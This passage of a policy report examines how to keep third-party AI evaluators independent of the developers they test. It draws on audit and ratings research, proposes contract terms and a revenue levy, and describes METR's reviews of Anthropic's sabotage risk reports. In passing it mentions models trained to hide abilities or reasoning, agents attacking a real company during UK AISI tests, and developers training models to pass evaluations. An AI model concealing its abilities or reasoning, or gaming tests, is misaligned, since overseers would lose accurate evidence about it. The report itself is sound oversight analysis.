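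METR's account of its pilot is the most direct evidence among these cases, because the evaluator itself says that its relationships with developers affected the process, the redactions and some of the wording. METR's view that its conclusions weren't affected deserves some weight, but METR is judging its own work, and outsiders haven't seen the material it left out.

Evaluators have published findings that embarrassed the companies supporting them, including METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, so developer support doesn't guarantee a favourable report. But an evaluator that publishes one damaging finding may still have softened another. Evaluators and developers are best placed to know whether this has happened, and they have reasons not to disclose it.

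Researchers could get better evidence by comparing two evaluators, one with developer support and one without, on the same tasks and the same model. They could do this with open-weight models or released products, but not properly with an unreleased closed model, because both evaluators would need the developer's permission to test it.

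## Setting terms that protect the tester's independence

There is little direct evidence from AI on who should choose and pay an evaluator, so the best guide is industries with a longer history of inspection. Researchers have measured how payment affects pollution audits and bond ratings. Drug reviews and aircraft certification offer less precise lessons about regulators that depend on the companies they oversee.

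### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The strongest evidence is a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there that could pollute heavily had to submit yearly audits, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly chose about half of 473 factories and worked with the state regulator to change the system for them (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

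Each of these factories had to use an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

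Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors were 80% less likely to do this under the new system. The factories also cut their pollution, and the dirtiest ones cut it most.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better auditors don't explain the improvement. Before the experiment, Gujarat already licensed auditors, could strike them off for false reports, and barred a firm from auditing the same factory more than three years in a row. Misreporting was still widespread, so licences and rotation may not protect AI testing either unless someone checks the testers' work.

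The low prices were another warning sign. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

The experiment can't show how much central payment achieved alone, because the researchers introduced it together with random assignment and repeat checks. They argue that each part needed the others. Without repeat checks, a factory could have bribed its assigned auditor. If factories had still chosen their auditors, auditors would have benefited from a reputation for leniency even with the checks. The researchers have some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but nothing similar for central payment.

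AI testing also differs from pollution auditing. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring the same chimney with the same instrument, but nobody knows the true extent of a model's dangerous abilities, so a funder would struggle to pay evaluators for accuracy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, while AI has only a few experienced evaluators. Gujarat's regulator could also have a factory's electricity cut off, whereas in the United States a developer can still refuse to be tested.

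### Bond ratings

A change in the bond market shows the effect of who pays more clearly. Until 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings of how likely companies were to repay their debts. It then started charging the companies that issued the bonds, as its rival Moody's had done since 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's switch. S&P's ratings had been lower than Moody's, but the difference disappeared once S&P charged issuers too.

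S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that posed a greater conflict of interest, either because they were likely to bring in higher fees or because they had lower credit quality. Jiang and colleagues put the average rise at about 20% of one rating category, which saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest at 1974 prices. The shift was too small to notice in a single rating, but the researchers found it because Moody's had rated the same bonds. Evaluators rarely test the same AI model for the same risk, so a similar bias in their reports would probably go unnoticed.

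The comparison with bond ratings is limited because a bond rating is a single grade on a fixed scale, while an AI evaluation may include dozens of scores and pages of interpretation. Bond issuers also default often enough for investors to learn which agency's ratings are reliable. But a model could have a dangerous ability for years before anyone used it, so a careless evaluation might never be exposed.

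A tester can be biased even if someone other than the developer pays for the testing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes research suggesting that raters paid by investors may favor those investors' interests, though scrutiny from sophisticated investors can counteract this. Similarly, an evaluator paid by a developer's rival might look too hard for faults.

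### Drug reviews and aircraft certification

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee when they apply to sell a new drug. The fee for a full application is now more than $4 million, and the company owes it whether or not the FDA approves the drug. The company can't take its application to a more lenient American agency, so paying the fee doesn't let it choose its reviewer.

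Industry money still brings some influence. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its review targets with the industry. The FDA aims to decide on most new drugs within six or ten months of accepting the application, which pressures its reviewers to finish on time. A levy on AI developers could create the same pressure if they expected faster tests in return. A company can't sell a drug just because the FDA has missed its target, but OpenAI's proposed federal law would allow a release after a missed deadline. CAISI also lacks the FDA's power to refuse approval.

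The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relied too heavily on Boeing when certifying the 737 MAX, letting the company's employees do much of the work on its behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. In 2020 a House committee criticised the conflict of interest in this arrangement and found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA. Congress then made the people manufacturers chose for such work subject to FAA approval.

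The MAX case is more like a developer testing its own model than like embedded evaluation, because METR's staff in Anthropic's offices still work for METR. The FAA also had the power to keep the plane out of service, so it was delegating an authority that no American AI tester has. But a developer that decides what outside evaluators see can mislead them in the same way the FAA was misled.

### A proposal for AI audits

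*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose lead author is Miles Brundage of the research organisation AVERI, proposes four levels of assurance, with stricter independence rules at higher levels. Some of its authors work for evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, that could benefit from greater demand for audits.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Rough cost | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
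| 1 | Mainly the company's statements, plus a few weeks of tests | $300,000–$600,000 | Abilities that take skilled elicitation to find, and deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Mainly evidence the auditor gathers over several months | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditor didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Full access and continuous monitoring over several years | Several million dollars a year | Highly sophisticated deception and tampered hardware |
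| 4 | Several independent teams, checks on the hardware and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain. It recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026, it described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible.

At level 1, an auditor would mostly have to disclose its conflicts of interest. Level 2 would add cooling-off periods and a more varied income, and at level 3 the money would have to come from someone other than the developer. Reserving the stricter rules for more ambitious audits helps keep the simpler ones affordable. But a level 1 auditor relies most on the developer's word, so it also needs protection from the developer's influence. The following terms would help at any level, and most cost little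 compared with the test. They are listed in the order the two sides would negotiate them.

### Choosing the evaluator

Developers usually choose their own evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, says its members use outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when to use them. Evaluators could no longer win repeat work by being lenient if someone other than the developer chose them.

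A public or independent body could keep a list of qualified evaluators for each subject and pick one for each test. Random assignment wouldn't work well yet, because evaluators specialise, and a lottery might send SecureBio's biologists to test a model's hacking ability. The developer could object to the choice for stated reasons, such as poor security or ties to a rival.

This would take time, and the body choosing the tester would need its own experts. The developer would also have to share secrets with people it hadn't picked. An easier option is to let people inside the company but outside its management choose the tester. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic, can request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report, but Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so. Requiring the trust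 to commission a review every year would be more reliable.

### Fixing the payment

Whoever pays should agree to the fee before the test begins and owe it regardless of the result. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators formed in December 2025, includes this rule in AEF-1, its first set of standards. Paying in advance is safer still, because the developer can't withhold money during a dispute over the draft report. New York's attorney general reached a similar agreement on upfront payment with the credit rating agencies in 2008, according to Duflo and colleagues.

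These terms stop a developer from using the fee to reward a good report. But a fixed fee gives the evaluator a reason to finish early, even when it has found something that needs more work. The contract can address this by letting the evaluator bill extra work at a daily rate, up to a limit, without asking the developer. The basic fee must also cover the real cost of the test, unlike the typical audit fee in Gujarat.

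An evaluator paid a fixed fee can still hope for future contracts. Financial auditors limit this problem by avoiding dependence on one client, with a typical threshold of 10% or 15% of yearly fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that this may be too strict for AI, which has few frontier developers. An evaluator that earned all its fees in equal shares from CAISI's five partners would get 20% from each, which is above both thresholds. With a 15% limit, an evaluator would need total fees of about $6.7 million a year before it could accept a $1 million audit. A low limit would therefore favour large consulting firms over specialist groups, unless the specialists' fees came from a common fund.

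### Guaranteeing enough tokens

If the developer provides free tokens, the two sides should agree on a minimum allowance in advance. The developer then can't lower the model's score by giving the evaluator too few tokens, or threaten to cut the allowance after a bad result. The evaluator should also have the right to buy more at the list price, or at an agreed price if the model is unreleased.

How fast the evaluator can use tokens matters as much as the total it receives. The $1.1 million hacking test described earlier would use up to 225 billion tokens. Finishing in four weeks would require about 93,000 tokens per second, day and night. With a limit of 10,000 per second, it would take about 37 weeks.

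The allowance should include a reserve for tests the developer spoils. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists faults that appear only after hours of running and model updates that invalidate earlier results. A 20% reserve would add about $225,000 to the cost of the example at list price. The developer would probably spend less than that, but it would have to set aside computing that paying customers might want.

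### Confirming which model the evaluator tested

The developer should state in writing which model version it supplied, which tools and safeguards were on, and how long the model could reason. After release, it should confirm that the public model is the same or list what changed. These statements make it harder for the developer to pass off a weaker or better-protected version as the real product.

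The evaluator also needs a way to check that the model it tested matches the public product. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that some providers have switched to weaker or compressed models without notice when their systems were overloaded, so a mismatch may not be deliberate. Rerunning 5% of the hacking example's attempts on the public product would cost about $56,000. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, a check this small would catch only large differences.

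The main drawback for the developer is less freedom to make late changes. If every change restarted the test, the developer might delay a useful safety fix. The contract should therefore distinguish between changes that only need to be reported, such as a corrected filter, and changes that require new tests, such as further training in hacking.

### Keeping questions and logs private

The developer should agree not to read, keep or train on the evaluator's questions or the model's answers without permission. This stops the developer from training later models to pass the test or preparing a defence before the report appears. Evaluators can also put a canary, a unique string of characters, in their test files. If a later model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on those files.

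Full privacy would make the test less safe. A developer that can't see what its model is doing may not notice an agent attacking a real company, as agents did during UK AISI's tests in July. As a compromise, software could monitor the runs and raise an alarm without showing the logs to the developer's staff. Staff could open the relevant logs in an emergency, and the developer would have to tell the evaluator which ones they read. Both sides would have to pay to set up this monitoring and test it before the evaluation.

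### Allowing time to finish

The agreement should set a minimum number of working days for testing, counted from when the evaluator's access works properly. If the developer replaces the model or its service fails, the evaluator should get the lost time back. That way, a developer can't avoid the hardest tests by supplying the model late.

Developers may object to this term more than to any other, because waiting can cost far more than testing. A company with annual revenue of $65 billion takes in about $1.25 billion a week, so if a new model would add 2% to that, each week's delay would cost $25 million. The two sides can reduce the delay by building and trying out the tests before the model is ready. The evaluator can also give the developer its most urgent findings before release and finish less urgent tests afterwards, as long as the report lists the tests that came too late to affect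 the release decision.

### Publishing the results

An evaluator should have the right to publish without the developer's approval. The developer would get a fixed period, such as ten working days, to correct factual errors and ask for redactions. Redactions would be allowed only for trade secrets, personal data, dangerous technical details and unfixed security flaws. If the developer missed the deadline, the evaluator could publish.

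The tester's report should mark each redaction where it occurs and say whether the hidden material affects the conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving the unredacted version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. It would also let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can. The company would then gain less by withholding evidence.

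These rights prevent the developer from suppressing or softening a report, but they increase the risk of leaks. A rival can infer even from a marked redaction that there is something worth hiding. The evaluator therefore has to accept penalties for careless disclosure, and both sides need a quick way to settle disputes, such as a mediator they choose before the test starts.

### Protecting evaluators and employees from retaliation

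The contract should cover several models or years, so that a developer can't easily drop an evaluator after one critical report. If the developer ended the contract early or narrowed the evaluator's access, it would have to give written reasons that the evaluator could publish. Evaluators would then feel less pressure to be lenient to keep their access. These terms might also force the developer to keep working with a poor evaluator, so the contract should let the developer end it for proven incompetence or a serious leak.

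The developer should also protect its employees by telling them which subjects they can discuss, giving them an approved way to contact the evaluator, and promising not to punish them for honest answers within those limits. Clear rules might have helped avoid the dispute over OpenAI citing Signal messages as grounds for dismissal. Some information could still leak, and the developer would have less control over what its staff said.

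Contract terms can't stop a developer from refusing to renew, but a legal right to access could. In April 2026 the European Commission was consulting on draft rules for evaluations under the AI Act. The campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed a draft provision that would give the Commission access to model weights, hosting systems and everything a developer's own employees can use. A regulator with such powers could appoint another evaluator if a developer forced one out. A private evaluator without a government appointment would still depend on its contract.

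### How METR discloses access and redactions

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the most detailed published examples of these terms in use. Anthropic argues in the reports that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR checks that argument using some nonpublic evidence.

For the first review, Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the redacted version it planned to publish. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) judged the redactions by four criteria:

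1. what kind of information they covered
2. whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were right
3. whether they balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's
4. whether the hidden material mattered to any of METR's disagreements with the report.

METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked every redaction in the text, which gave readers some assurance that nothing else was missing.

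The review lists the private evidence METR saw, including Anthropic's answers to a checklist of assumptions, such as whether the company had trained the model to hide an ability. METR published the checklist but not the answers. It wanted to check for contradictions by interviewing employees who hadn't seen the answers, but had done only one interview by the time it published.

METR's follow-up questions led Anthropic to correct its report at least once. Anthropic had first said that its training put negligible pressure on the model's written-out reasoning. Such pressure could teach a model to hide what it is thinking. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible.

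METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) discusses five redactions. METR thought all five were broadly justified, but said that Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside, and that the reason given for another redaction was incomplete. METR also disclosed that it had reworded one minor criticism in its own review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

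The next review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was more critical. It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and had reported that none believed the model met the company's threshold for replacing an entry-level researcher. METR learned that one of them had never directly answered the question. Anthropic made no redactions to this review.

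METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for the corrections it expected from Anthropic. An appendix lists the criticisms METR dropped and explains why. Because METR published more than its final view, readers can see what was wrong with the first version of the risk report.

Anthropic could veto publication of either 2026 review altogether, a serious weakness that METR disclosed. Anthropic let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so readers could have noticed if one never appeared, but they wouldn't have known its findings. METR's October agreement with Anthropic gives the company no such veto.

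### Paying through a levy

A levy would separate the evaluator's income from the developer it tests. Tech Policy Press published a proposal for an AI Assessment Fund that frontier companies would pay into and the Frontier Model Forum would help start. A voluntary fund could begin quickly, but a company could stop paying after a critical report. A compulsory levy would avoid that problem but require a law.

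The sums involved are small for the largest developers. IFP's full budget for CAISI is $84 million a year. In late September 2026, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Neither figure is confirmed. If they are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year, and the rate would be:

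*$84 million ÷ $135 billion ≈ 0.06% of revenue*

OpenAI would pay about $44 million and Anthropic about $40 million. The revenue figures used here project recent sales over a whole year, so actual revenue over the past 12 months would be lower. But even if actual revenue were half the reported total, the rate would be only about 0.12%. Testing 12 releases a year thoroughly in three subjects would raise the total budget to about $118 million, or 0.09% of reported revenue. Including Google, Meta and other developers would lower the rate.

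A government could also base the levy on training compute (the computing a developer uses to build its models) or on the number of tests. The table divides $84 million among OpenAI, Anthropic and an imaginary company with revenue of $1 billion. Its illustrative assumptions are that the imaginary company uses 20% of the three companies' training compute and needs 6 of the 36 test campaigns, and that OpenAI and Anthropic split the rest of both equally.

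| Basis for the levy | OpenAI | Anthropic | Small developer | Small developer's share of its own revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $43.2 million | $40.1 million | $0.6 million | 0.06% |
| Training compute | $33.6 million | $33.6 million | $16.8 million | 1.7% |
| Number of tests | $35 million | $35 million | $14 million | 1.4% |

Revenue is the easiest of the three to check, because companies already keep accounts for tax. But a developer with little revenue could release a powerful open-weight model and pay almost nothing. Officials would also need rules for companies like Google, whose AI is built into products that earn money in other ways.

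A fee on training compute would apply to developers even before they had many customers, and large training runs tend to produce the models that most need testing. But companies rarely publish how much compute they use. *Frontier AI Auditing* says that tracking it reliably is technically difficult, and that auditors in less demanding audits would probably have to take the developer's word. A developer might also keep a training run just below the threshold for the fee.

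Charging per test would match payments most closely to costs, but it would discourage testing. In the example, each campaign would cost the developer about $2.3 million, giving the developer a reason to describe a major update as a minor one. An evaluator that chose to test a fourth subject would also add to the developer's bill.

A levy on revenue, with a minimum payment for any company that releases a frontier model, is therefore the best of the three options. The government should first decide how much money testing needs, then divide that total among the companies in proportion to their revenue. If the levy were a fixed percentage of revenue, the testing budget would fall whenever AI sales fell, even if the models were as dangerous as before.

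### Who should allot the money

The Frontier Model Forum shouldn't make the spending decisions, because developers could use the fund to choose lenient evaluators. Giving the White House or the Commerce Department sole control would also be risky, because officials who can stop CAISI from publishing could use the fund to silence outside evaluators too.

A better arrangement would have the tax authority collect the levy and Congress guarantee part of it to the public tester. An independent board would allot the rest to outside evaluators. Its members would serve fixed terms and have no financial ties to developers or to the evaluators they fund. They would publish their decisions and pay a second evaluator to repeat some tests, the closest equivalent to the repeat checks in Gujarat. The same fund could pay the fees of licensed private verifiers.

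The outside share need not be large. Adding $20 million a year to CAISI's $84 million would raise its funding from 0.06% to 0.08% of the reported revenue. At $1 million per audit, the extra money would pay for a level 2 audit of each of CAISI's five partners and leave $15 million for other tests and repeat checks. There might be too few qualified evaluators to use all the money, so the board should be able to save unspent funds or use them for training.

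*Frontier AI Auditing* doesn't recommend a particular way to pay evaluators, because there is little evidence on which works best. It suggests considering payment by insurers, since they lose money if they misjudge a risk. That could work for accidents that lead to claims, but would probably work less well for a catastrophe too large for the insurer to cover, because the insurer would have little reason to measure losses beyond what it could pay. A government could try a small levy for three years and compare its evaluators' findings with those of evaluators that developers pay directly.

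### A checklist for judging a published evaluation

Readers can judge an evaluation's independence only if the report describes how it was done. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends sharing as much as possible by default, so that readers can see the evaluation's limits and other evaluators can repeat it where feasible. These questions cover the most important points:

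1. **Who chose the evaluator?** If the developer did, find out whether it has dropped others.
2. **Who paid, and how much?** Include free tokens, equipment and any other work for the same developer. Be suspicious of a fee too low to cover the test.
3. **Which model did the evaluator test?** The report should name the version, tools and safeguards, and say how they differ from the released product.
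4. **How hard did the evaluator try?** Look for the token budget, number of attempts and set-ups tried. If scores were still rising at the limit, treat them as minimums.
5. **Could the developer see the questions or logs?** If so, give less weight to later scores on the same test.
6. **How long did the evaluator have?** The report should list any tests it had to shorten or drop.
7. **What did the developer refuse to share?** A report that doesn't mention any limits on access is probably incomplete.
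8. **Could the developer change or block the report?** Look for marked redactions, their reasons, and a statement on whether they affect the conclusions.
9. **What did the developer fix before publication?** The report should describe the original problem as well as the repaired system.
10. **Has anyone repeated the test?** Agreement between evaluators with different funders is better evidence than a promise of independence from either.

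Missing answers limit what an evaluation can support, though they don't prove it wrong. If a report doesn't identify the model version or the token budget, a finding that the model lacks a dangerous ability deserves little weight. A finding that the model has the ability can still be convincing if the evaluator publishes enough evidence, because one verified success proves the ability.
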